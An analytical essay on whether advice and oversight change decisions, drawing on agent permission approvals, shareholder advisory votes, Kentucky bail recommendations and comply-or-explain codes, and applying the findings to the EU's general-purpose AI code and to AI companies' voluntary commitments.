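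*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners, in which 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, so they may overstate how careful people are. One interviewee said it was tempting to approve everything because stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent.

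Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem worsens with use. An overseer needs knowledge of the task, an understanding of what the agent is doing and the habit of questioning it. People keep these abilities by doing the work that the agent takes over. The better the agent performs, the less practice its overseer gets, and the less prepared the overseer is for the rare case that needs intervention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

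They add that developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train the next version on them. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favor confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder. Developers could weaken oversight this way without intending to.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Anthropic's testers and Dissanayake's programmers show that people miss a great deal during a single session. The evidence that oversight damages skill over months comes mostly from other kinds of automation, studies of AI-assisted writing and learning, and developers' self-reports. The training loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine leaves the user to act, while an agent acts by itself. However,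 Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* provides some evidence of adaptation. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced a weak form of oversight with a better one, though these frequencies don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose do not rely on the overseer's attention at the moment of decision. An operator can rotate staff, assign the review to someone who does not benefit from approval, or have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's. It can also plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers.

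### From clinicians and programmers to other operators

Clinicians and programmers respond to alerts alone, in seconds, many times a day, and most of the alerts they see are unimportant. Some staff at AI companies work in similar conditions, such as those who review accounts that software has flagged for possible misuse. Alert fatigue is a serious risk for them, and adding more flags could make it worse.

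A company's management has days or weeks to respond to an evaluator's report on a new model. If it goes ahead despite a warning, the likely reason is the cost of delay rather than habit, so a clearer alert or another remedy for inattention would not change its decision. A judge who sees a risk score before deciding on bail falls somewhere between management and a person who overrides alerts out of habit, because the judge handles many cases but has to justify each decision separately.

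The people harmed by a bad decision also differ. A programmer who approves a bad command may lose their own files. A clinician who ignores a good warning harms a patient, but has a professional duty to that patient and may have to answer for the result. When a company releases an unsafe model, much of the harm may fall on people it has never dealt with. The programmers' approval rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often a company would override an evaluator.

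The effect of making overrides take more work probably carries over better, because it doesn't depend on inattention alone. A company could require a senior executive to sign a written reason before a release against an evaluator's advice. The Philadelphia trial suggests that this requirement would change some decisions, that its effect might fade, and that someone should watch for harm from delays, such as delays to an urgent security fix.

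## Natural experiments with advisory votes and recommended decisions

The Philadelphia hospitals could randomly assign clinicians to receive an alert, but nobody has randomly assigned companies to receive an evaluator's advice. A close vote or a change in the law can sometimes substitute for random assignment. Shareholders of American companies vote every year on hundreds of proposals that boards may ignore, and some pass or fail narrowly. In Kentucky, a 2011 law attached a recommendation to some bail decisions and not to others. In both cases, researchers can estimate what the decision-makers would have done without the advice.

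### Votes that barely pass

Companies where shareholder proposals pass may be worse run or have more active investors than companies where they fail, so simply comparing the two groups can't show the effect of the vote. Regression discontinuity avoids most of this problem by comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff. A company where a proposal wins 50.1 percent of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9 percent, since a few shareholders could have tipped either result. But only the first proposal has passed, so if the two boards behave differently afterward, passing is the likely cause. Because very few votes are that close, researchers usually include a wider range of votes, estimate how the outcome they are studying changes with vote share on each side of the cutoff, and measure the jump at 50 percent.

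In *The Vote Is Cast*, Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012) applied this method to 3,984 governance proposals that shareholders of large American companies voted on between 1997 and 2007. Most were recommendations to the board, many of them to drop a defense against hostile takeovers. The researchers left out management's proposals because managers can withdraw those they expect to lose, which would make companies on either side of the cutoff differ.

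According to Cuñat and colleagues, passing made a board 20.7 percentage points more likely to carry out a proposal. They took this figure from Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010), in *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders*. Boards in that study carried out 23.9 percent of the proposals that won 50 to 60 percent of the vote. Among 126 proposals that won between 30 and 50 percent, they carried out four, or 3.2 percent. The figure appears to be the difference between these two rates:

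0.239 − 0.032 = 0.207

An acceptance rate leaves out this subtraction, and here the number subtracted is observed rather than guessed. But the two groups cover wide ranges of support, and all four failed proposals that boards carried out had won more than 40 percent. The jump at exactly 50 percent may therefore be smaller than the difference between the groups.

Share prices at companies where a proposal narrowly passed also gained 1.3 percent on the day of the vote, relative to those where one narrowly failed. Passing only makes adoption more likely, so adoption itself must be worth more than 1.3 percent to investors. Cuñat and colleagues estimate its value at 2.8 percent, after allowing for later proposals that a success encourages. Companies where a proposal passed also made fewer acquisitions and spent less on capital projects afterwards, which suggests that managers changed their conduct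 as well as the company's rules. Proposals to remove takeover defenses produced most of the effect on share prices.

Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe (2015), in *Say Pays! Shareholder Voice and Firm Performance*, then studied 250 proposals from 2006 to 2010 that asked boards to hold a regular advisory vote on executive pay. Management opposed more than 99 percent of them. Boards were 40 to 50 percentage points more likely to adopt the vote if the proposal narrowly passed. At Verizon, for example, a proposal won 50.18 percent in 2007, and the board decided to hold pay votes from 2009. Share prices rose by 1.8 to 2.7 percent on the day a proposal passed. Dividing the middle of that range by the middle of the change in probability gives the approximate value of adopting the vote:

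2.25% ÷ 0.45 = 5%

Profitability improved over the following year, but Cuñat and colleagues found no consistent change in the amount or form of chief executives' pay. They suggest that executives treated the pay vote as a regular vote of confidence and ran the company better. Someone who looked only at pay would have concluded that the vote had no effect.

These estimates apply to closely contested proposals and are weak evidence about those that win 10 or 90 percent of the vote. They also measure benefits to investors. A recommendation that made an AI company safer at its shareholders' expense could get a very different response.

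### Why boards became more responsive

Ertimur and colleagues studied 620 governance proposals that won a majority between 1997 and 2004. In all but two cases, the board had opposed the proposal before the vote, so carrying it out meant reversing a public position. The sample therefore largely excludes changes that boards had already planned. It may also understate shareholders' influence, because a board that accepts a proposal early can persuade its sponsor to withdraw it before the vote.

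In 1997, boards carried out 5 of 31 such proposals (16 percent) within a year. In 2003 they carried out 66 of 156 (42 percent), though the votes had no more legal force than before. At the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, the board had ignored six majority votes in a row for the same proposal, to have every director stand for election each year.

Ertimur and colleagues argue that the consequences of refusing had become more serious. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in 2001 and 2002, investors campaigned against directors who ignored majority votes. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended withholding support from such directors. CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, put the directors' companies on a public list of poor performers. Companies also faced the threat of binding rules. In December 2003, an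 association of pension funds asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to let shareholders nominate directors at companies that repeatedly ignored majority votes. The commission's chairman reportedly liked the idea.

Differences between proposals also suggest that boards responded to pressure. Raising support from 55 to 70 percent made a board about 10 percentage points more likely to act. Boards were also more likely to act if a union or an institution had made the proposal, or if another company in the industry had recently adopted a similar one. Board independence made no detectable difference. Some proposals won more votes for than against but did not meet a stricter legal test for formal approval. Among proposals with 50 to 60 percent support, boards carried out 24.4 percent of those that met the test and 21.7 percent of those that did not.

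Directors who ignored majority shareholder votes were more likely to lose their seats. About 15 percent of the outside directors in the sample left the board within a year. That probability was 2.8 percentage points lower, or about a fifth, when the board carried out the proposal, and a third lower if the proposal had won more than 70 percent of the vote. Directors who carried out proposals were also less likely to lose seats at other companies. Ferri told CFO magazine that ignoring a vote embarrasses even directors who win re-election. The link may not be causal, because boards that listen to shareholders may have other qualities that protect their members, but accounting restatements and lawsuits did not explain it.

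Changes to how directors are elected test this pressure more directly. Under the traditional American rule, a director running unopposed could win with a single vote, whereas majority voting requires more votes for than against. In *Does the Director Election System Matter?*, Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013) found that boards became more responsive to shareholders after switching to majority voting.

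Even under this pressure, boards carried out only 31 percent of the 620 proposals within a year and about half eventually. Some boards said they wanted to see whether support would last. In 2004, for instance, the oilfield company Baker Hughes promised to act if a proposal won as much support as it had the year before. But when shareholders resubmitted a proposal that had won a majority, it won again 89 percent of the time, so boards learned very little by waiting for another vote.

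### Britain's advisory and binding votes on pay

At the end of 2002 Britain became the first country to require an annual advisory vote on executive pay. Ferri and Maber (2013), in *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation*, found that companies responded to negative votes by removing terms that critics called rewards for failure, such as generous severance contracts. Companies did this even when the opposing minority was far too small to defeat the pay report. The study compared companies where more than 20 percent of votes went against the report with similar companies where less than 5 percent did. According to a summary by Ferri (2012), the companies with more opposition were more likely to remove such terms after the vote, and those with less were more likely to have removed them beforehand, presumably to avoid opposition.

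Pay also became more sensitive to poor performance. Ferri and Maber found no similar change on London's junior stock market, the Alternative Investment Market, whose companies did not have to hold the vote. In a 2009 draft of the study, they reported that companies with unusually high pay made this change whether or not many shareholders had voted against them, so the prospect of a bad result was apparently enough to move some boards.

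The 2009 draft found that the vote did not change the overall level or growth of pay. Conyon and Sadler (2010), in *Shareholder Voting and Directors' Remuneration Report Legislation*, found little evidence that companies that had faced strong opposition paid executives less or gave them more of their pay in shares. These results are compatible with Ferri and Maber's if boards removed the terms that investors disliked and left the amounts alone. The vote was also not purely advisory, because Britain's governance code required managers who went against a pay vote to explain themselves to shareholders, as VoxEU notes.

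In October 2013 Britain made part of the vote binding. Companies now need shareholders' approval for their future pay policy at least once every three years, while the vote on the previous year's pay remains advisory. Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Jarvis studied large listed British companies in the FTSE 350 index from 2009 to 2017 in *Is say on pay working?*. They found that opposition was generally low, that companies facing strong opposition changed their pay practices, and that pay became more closely tied to performance.

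Ferri and Maber had found much the same under the advisory vote, so it is unclear what making the vote binding added. Britain introduced the binding vote for all these companies at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. It also began to require companies to publish a single figure for each director's total pay, which could have changed practice on its own. A binding vote forces a board to act only when shareholders reject the policy, and they seldom do. Shiwakoti and colleagues also mention the housebuilder Persimmon, which forced out its chief executive over his pay even though the company had exceeded its targets. The company seems to have acted because of bad publicity rather than a lost binding vote.

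In Australia, shareholder votes on pay reports are advisory, but repeatedly ignoring them puts directors' positions at risk. If more than 25 percent of votes oppose the report, the company must explain the next year what it has done in response. If opposition exceeds 25 percent again, directors other than the chief executive may have to stand for re-election.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

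After an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the defendant may leave jail before trial. Many judges set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to be released. Kentucky judges could already see a calculated estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. From June 2011, a new law required them to consider this estimate and recommended against money bail when the risk was low or moderate. Judges could still require money bail but had to give a reason.

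Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions before and after the law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of information. The state calculated the risk scores in the same way throughout, and high-risk cases, which received no lenient recommendation, served as a comparison group. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent in low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Part of this increase arose because the law also required judges to look at the scores, which Albright estimated they had previously used in about 80 percent of cases. After correcting for this, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

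Albright also looked at defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Judges could tell without an algorithm that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows an official recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The duty to give a reason may also have discouraged judges from departing from the recommendation, and the estimates do not clearly separate these two effects. Albright also cites evidence from sentencing guidelines that even mistaken recommendations influence judges. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that when officials miscalculated a recommended sentence, the error affected the sentence the judge imposed.

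The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who published the first study of Kentucky's law in 2018, found a marked change in the bail that judges set but a smaller increase in releases. Presumably, some defendants who were spared money bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home anyway. Both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* puts the initial increase in releases at 13 percent and reports that more than half of it had disappeared by 2016. Albright's data end in 2013, so the larger estimates describe the law's early years.

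Criminal Legal News gives two possible reasons for the decline. Later changes in the law gave judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations, and nobody monitored how often they did so, which would weaken any duty to give reasons. Elections may also have mattered. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that political pressure on judges who must win and keep their posts hinders such reforms. A crime by a released defendant can end up in a campaign advertisement, while needlessly detaining a harmless one rarely attracts attention.

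Judges also overrode the recommendations unevenly. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their decisions more. An average compliance rate can hide such a pattern. An AI company could follow nine easy recommendations and reject a tenth that would delay a release.

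Kentucky's experience is not unusual. The vast majority of places that use pretrial risk assessment tools treat the recommendations as advice, which judges frequently ignore, according to *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024).

### Information and pressure

Close votes are probably the best available test of whether advice works by informing the people who receive it. A board learns almost exactly as much about shareholders' opinions from a result of 49.9 percent as from 50.1 percent. If boards used votes only to learn, they would become steadily more likely to act as support rose, with no jump at 50 percent. The jump of 40 to 50 points for pay votes must therefore come mainly from something else about passing, such as the embarrassment of defying a majority or the campaign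 that may follow. This fits Malenko's account, in which advisory votes become binding in effect once support is high enough.

Boards may still respond more to larger majorities partly because of the information they provide. A board may act more readily on 70 percent support than on 55 percent because it takes the larger vote as better evidence that the proposal is good. Ertimur and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with this explanation. The increase in boards' responsiveness after 2001 is harder to explain this way, although the scandals may have convinced some directors that shareholders had been right.

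In Kentucky, the recommendation changed decisions without adding a new prediction, which is further evidence that advice doesn't work only by giving people information. But judges who followed the recommendation got some protection from blame, whereas corporate directors could lose their seats if they refused advice. Both incentives could operate inside an AI company. A safety manager who wants to postpone a release can point to an evaluator's warning when colleagues complain about lost revenue. A manager who wants to go ahead can use a favorable report in the same way, even if the evaluator tested very little.

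Boards became more responsive to advisory votes over several years, while judges became less responsive to recommendations. One likely reason is that investors tracked which boards ignored them and could act on it at the next annual meeting, whereas nobody tracked overrides by Kentucky judges. The two settings differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Which of these conditions AI companies face

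A director who ignores a majority advisory vote is publicly identified, serves a fixed term and often holds seats on other boards that they could lose. The heads of the large AI companies are just as well known, but outsiders seldom learn who decided to go ahead despite an evaluator's warning or who argued against doing so. A company could easily change this by publicly naming the executive who must respond to each review.

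AI evaluators also have nothing like a vote count. Anyone can see that 62 percent is a majority and compare it with the next year's result. But a reader could cite METR's May review of Anthropic either as criticism of the company's evidence or as reassurance about the risk. An evaluator could reduce this ambiguity by numbering its recommendations and publishing how many remain open, though a count would not distinguish minor recommendations from serious ones.

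The largest difference is that shareholders of listed companies can vote out directors who refuse their advice, while METR cannot. At Meta and Alphabet, however, the founders hold shares with extra votes, which makes it very hard for outside investors to defeat them. Investors' goals may also differ from a safety evaluator's. Ertimur and colleagues note that no shareholder proposal on social or environmental issues won a majority between 2002 and 2004, so the studies of majority votes contain almost no cases in which the advice mainly protected people outside the company.

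Governments and courts can penalize AI companies. The White House accord of September 2026 may become law, and British Columbia's suit against OpenAI could end in damages. But these penalties are uncertain, may take years and fall mainly on the company, whereas a director who defied shareholders could lose their board seat within a year.

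## Company records under comply-or-explain codes

Comply-or-explain codes leave a much fuller record than shareholder votes, which show only how boards respond to a few contested proposals. Under the codes, companies must report on dozens of recommendations every year, including undisputed ones. Researchers have read thousands of these reports to learn which recommendations companies follow and whether they give real reasons for rejecting the others.

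### From recommendation to judgment

Britain's Cadbury Committee proposed comply-or-explain in 1992 as a way to improve how companies are run without imposing one set of rules on all of them. Most countries now have their own codes, according to Rose's *Firm Performance and Comply or Explain Disclosure in Corporate Governance* (2016). The British process has four steps:

1. A regulator publishes recommended practices. Those listed in ECGI's *Corporate Governance in the United Kingdom* include separating the jobs of chair and chief executive and evaluating the board every year.
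2. Each company states in its annual report whether it followed them. It may reject a practice, but the stock exchange listing rules require it to disclose that it has done so, as the lawyer Mike Flockhart notes.
3. The company explains each departure.
4. Investors decide whether the explanation is good enough. If not, they can question the board, vote against directors or sell their shares.

In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that publishes the British code, says a company explaining a departure from the code should give the background, justify its alternative, consider the risks, say whether and when it will comply, and write clearly and persuasively. The FRC cites Rolls-Royce as a model. In January 2020, Rolls-Royce appointed a pay committee chair who had served on the committee for five months instead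 of the recommended twelve. The company explained whose departure had created the vacancy and described the new chair's experience in detail. Another company, whose chair was not independent when appointed, wrote only that the other directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

Comply-or-explain depends on someone reading the explanations and acting on them. This can fail because a shareholder who does so pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a fund owns 0.5 percent of a company worth $2 billion, and that challenging a poor explanation would cost the fund $20,000 and raise the company's value by 0.1 percent. Shareholders together would gain $2 million, but the fund would gain only $10,000, so it has no financial reason to act.

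Investors may also judge departures by how well the share price is doing rather than by the explanation. *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) cites a 2006 study by MacNeil and Li in which this seemed to be true of 18 large British companies that repeatedly departed from the code. If so, a successful company's explanation would matter little to investors.

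Neither regulators nor auditors reliably checked companies' explanations. In 2012 the UK's Financial Reporting Council rejected the idea that regulators should check them, preferring to rely on shareholders. Auditors had to review only whether companies disclosed departures from nine provisions, not the reasons for those departures. In the two years that Shrives and Brennan studied, no auditor raised a concern, and several referred to an outdated version of the code.

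### What the explanations contain

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose during the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations, and many gave none.

For each of eight provisions, Arcot and colleagues compared how often non-compliant companies gave a specific reason with how often they gave none. According to Rose, the ratio was lowest for provisions on the number of outside and independent directors and on pay committee membership. Arcot and colleagues inferred that companies benefited least from flexibility on these provisions, since a company with a good reason would presumably have stated it. By this reasoning, years of comply-or-explain records can help a regulator decide which recommendations to make binding.

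Shrives and Brennan judged explanations by seven measures: how long, readable, complete and specific they were, where they appeared in the annual report, whether the company had copied them, and whether auditors had commented on them. They applied these measures to FTSE 350 companies in the first year of two versions of the code.

| Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reporting a departure | 204 of 273 (75%) | 125 of 269 (47%) |
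| Explanations specific to the company | 194 (45%) | 84 (40%) |
| General explanations | 111 (25%) | 68 (33%) |
| Missing or inadequate explanations | 133 (30%) | 56 (27%) |
| Companies that named each provision beside its description | 36% | 58% |
| Average length per departure | 74 words | 87 words |

Companies improved the form of their explanations more than the content. They named the provisions more often and wrote slightly more, but the overall share of explanations specific to the company fell. That share rose from 39 to 51 percent among the 100 largest companies but fell from 47 to 35 percent among the next 250. The largest companies attract more public attention, which may have pushed them to write better explanations.

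Most explanations were hard to read, and only three of the 646 were as easy as standard English on a common readability scale. Shrives and Brennan also used plagiarism software to check 32 explanations for having the same person as chair and chief executive. Any wording these shared with other companies' texts came from the code itself, so vagueness was a bigger problem than copying in this small sample.

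Companies seem to explain themselves better when somebody is likely to read the explanation. Shrives and Brennan summarize a study by Hooghiemstra (2012), which scored the explanations Dutch listed companies gave from 2005 to 2009, using 331 annual observations. It gave one point for a missing explanation, two for a generic one and four for a specific one. On average, companies departed from nearly six provisions a year. They gave specific reasons for about 2.2 of these, generic reasons for 2.7 and no reason for 0.8. Explanations were less informative at companies with weaker boards, fewer financial analysts following them, more debt and more widely scattered shareholders. The result for scattered shareholders fits the example of the fund, because an owner with a large stake keeps more of the benefit of challenging a poor explanation. However, institutional investors such as pension funds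 made no apparent difference to how informative explanations were.

Companies may also depart from a code because they have something to hide. Andres and Theissen (2008, summarized in Shrives and Brennan) studied 150 German companies and found that those that paid their executives more than average were less likely to follow a recommendation to disclose each executive's pay. An AI developer with poor test results would have a similar reason to reject a recommendation to publish them.

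In Greece, many companies neither complied nor explained. Nerantzidis (2015), in *Measuring the quality of the “comply or explain” approach*, checked the statements and websites of 144 listed companies for 2011 against 52 items. On average, the companies complied with 35 percent of the items and did not explain about 41 percent of their departures. The companies were not a random sample, so the rates for all Greek companies may differ. Those that gave no explanation probably did not expect trouble from investors or regulators, or they would have written at least a standard excuse.

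### Rising compliance as success or box-ticking

In Shrives and Brennan's samples, the share of British companies claiming full compliance rose from 25 percent in 2004/5 to 53 percent in 2011/12. This could mean that the code worked. Rose cites a 2005 study of 408 German companies by Werder and colleagues, who found companies starting to follow recommended practices. Rose concludes that soft law may be an efficient way to improve how listed companies are run.

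Shrives and Brennan suspect that many companies comply because it is safer than explaining. Suppose a recommended practice would cost a company $200,000 and bring in $50,000. Departing from the code, even for a good reason, carries a 10 percent chance of a dispute with investors that would cost $2 million. The expected cost of departing is $200,000 and the net cost of complying is $150,000, so the company adopts a practice that does not suit it. The compliance rate rises, but the company is worse off than if investors had accepted a good explanation.

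Falsely claiming to comply takes even less effort. The FRC found several companies that reported full compliance but had clearly departed from the code without disclosing it. Compliance rates taken from company statements therefore overstate how many companies follow the code, though nobody knows by how much.

Shrives and Brennan's figures allow a rough test of the two interpretations. If investors had mainly pressed companies to give up poorly justified departures from the code, missing and inadequate explanations should have declined fastest. They fell by 58 percent between the two years, almost the same as the 57 percent fall in company-specific explanations. Companies with their own reasons for departing apparently gave up their departures about as often as companies without any. The test is weak because the code and the companies in the index changed in that time, and because a specific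 explanation can still be a bad one.

The FRC now accepts much of the criticism. In March, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that companies, investors and their advisers had come to view departures with suspicion. As a result, companies declared full compliance even where another arrangement would have served their shareholders better.

The number of reported departures has since risen. In November 2025 the FRC (2025) found that companies were giving increasingly clear explanations, and 25 of the 100 companies it sampled reported a departure. A year later, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) put the number at 39 of 100. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and length of service, and annual reviews of the board's performance. The FRC welcomed the increase as active use of the code's flexibility, but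 found that the quality of explanations was inconsistent and needed to improve. The 2026 review was also the first to use a new version of the code, so the increase does not necessarily mean that companies became more candid.

The FRC also found that annual reports too often described what boards had reviewed, discussed or decided without explaining what changed as a result. For example, 68 of the 100 companies considered AI in their risk frameworks, but that figure does not show whether any of them used AI differently afterwards.

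### Why better results do not prove that codes work

Canadian records look more favorable. Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, scored companies on 47 recommended practices. For each practice, a company received one point for adopting it, two for explaining an alternative that served the same purpose, and none for doing neither. A company that adopted 40 practices and explained alternatives to the other seven would score 54, while one that adopted 40 and ignored the rest would score 40. Counting only adopted practices would give both companies the same score.

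Fewer than 7 percent of the companies adopted all 47 practices, but about 45 percent complied with 42 to 46. Having an independent chair was the practice they adopted least often and the one for which they most often explained an alternative. Luo and Salterio link such departures to a shortage of qualified directors in Canada. Companies with higher scores had clearly higher market values and slightly higher returns on shareholders' equity. These associations weakened or disappeared when Luo and Salterio used more conventional scoring. They conclude that companies do not, on average, use the flexibility to avoid improving.

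Their results suggest that an explained alternative can be as good as the recommended practice, but not that either made companies more valuable. A capable board may run the business well and write good explanations. A profitable company can more easily afford extra directors and staff to prepare its reports. In both cases, compliance and performance would rise together even if the code had no effect.

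Other studies have the same difficulty. *Governance disclosure quality and market valuation of firms in UK and Germany* covers 120 companies from 2007 to 2011 and reports that British companies that complied or explained well had higher market values. It also reports that earlier studies variously found a positive relationship between compliance and performance, a negative one or none. Some researchers look for an "instrument", something that affects performance only through compliance. According to Rose, Renders and colleagues (2010) used this method in a study of 14 European countries and found a positive link, though they admitted that good instruments are hard to find. The close shareholder votes that Cuñat and colleagues studied provide stronger evidence of cause and effect.

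Rose's study of Danish companies gives a reason not to judge safety advice by its effect on profits. Companies that complied or explained more fully on board composition and pay were more profitable, but the study found no such link for risk management and internal controls. The recommendations on risk and controls are the ones most like an AI evaluator's advice. A control that prevents a rare disaster may add nothing to profits in most years, and if the disaster would mainly hurt outsiders, the company's accounts may never show the benefit.

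### The EU's code for general-purpose AI models

The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Independent experts prepared it, and it came out in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), all providers of these models can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

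Kroet (2025) reported in August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, though it notes that some signatures take time to appear. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, but the Commission lists it as a signatory of a separate code on AI-generated content.

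A company that does not sign the EU code still has to obey the AI Act. For example, xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright, and a company that signs none of the code must do the same for all its duties. The EU code is only partly non-binding, because an AI provider can reject its methods but not the legal duties behind them. A British company under a comply-or-explain code has more freedom, since it can reject both a recommended practice and its purpose if its investors tolerate the explanation.

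Signing is also easier, because the European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code and promises them more predictability and less administrative work. These advantages may push providers toward the code, as fear of criticism pushes British companies toward full compliance. Whether that is a problem depends on how good the code is. Standard safety measures may be inefficient for an unusual developer, but they also make it harder for a developer to save money by exposing the public to more risk.

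Signatories also help shape how the code works in practice. In January 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others held the first meeting of a task force led by the Commission's AI Office, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Taking part may make signatories more willing to comply. Rose cites research by Sanderson and colleagues (2010), which found that compliance in Britain and Germany depended partly on how involved companies had been in writing and revising the codes. But the task force also gives AI companies a chance to argue for interpretations of the code that suit them.

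The AI Office is the main reader of providers' answers. It gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. It sent additional questions to providers with the most advanced models.

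*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The FRC found that British annual reports too often leave out that kind of information.

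By early December, enforcement had lasted only four months, too short to show whether the code changes what companies do. Comparing signatories with other providers would not settle the question, because companies that already met most of the code had more reason to sign. Enforcement also reached every company at once, as Britain's binding vote on pay did.

The AI Office has far fewer companies to follow than British investors do, so it could realistically read every answer from every leading developer, although critics have questioned the pace and resourcing of its work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Checking the answers is harder. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify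 claims about computing power and test results. An investor can check in the annual report whether a company's chair is also its chief executive, but to verify a developer's account of how a model behaved in testing, the AI Office would have to repeat the tests or send someone to do so.

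## Scoring of AI companies against their voluntary commitments

The AI Office can demand an answer from the companies it supervises, but nobody had that power over the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Outside researchers have therefore had to judge from public documents whether the companies kept them. Their scores show which commitments there is public evidence of companies keeping, but are much weaker evidence of whether making a commitment changed what a company did.

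### Eight commitments and 30 indicators

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

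| Commitment | Indicators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk named in the commitment |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | Average 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
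| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average 34%; 8 companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | Average 92%; 14 companies got full marks |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | All 16 reported capabilities; all but Apple reported inappropriate uses |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
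| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent). Anthropic followed with 80.0 percent, Google with 76.7, Microsoft with 73.3, and Amazon and Meta with 66.7 each. IBM scored 53.3 percent, most of the others scored between 37 and 50, and Apple earned four points (13.3 percent). The average in the published results is 53.3 percent. Summaries of the paper give 52 or 54, and the 52 probably comes from an error in Adobe's score. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7 percent, but its group averages are consistent only with a score of 50.

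Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single disputed answer could have erased OpenAI's lead over Anthropic.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic described a program to detect threats from its own staff.

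Some of the high scores are also misleading. Only eight of the companies made models that produce audio or images, but the others still got full credit for marking such content. If a company earned 11 of 30 points, four of them this way, excluding those four indicators would lower its score from 37 percent to 27 percent (7 of 26).

### Early and late signers

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0 percent on average, while those that signed in September scored 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the two extra months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

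The paper's other results support this explanation. Six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Its members averaged 74.4 percent, while all other companies averaged 40.7 percent. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 36.7 percent, below the average for later signers. Being a leading developer therefore predicts a company's score better than signing early does.

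### Disclosure and change

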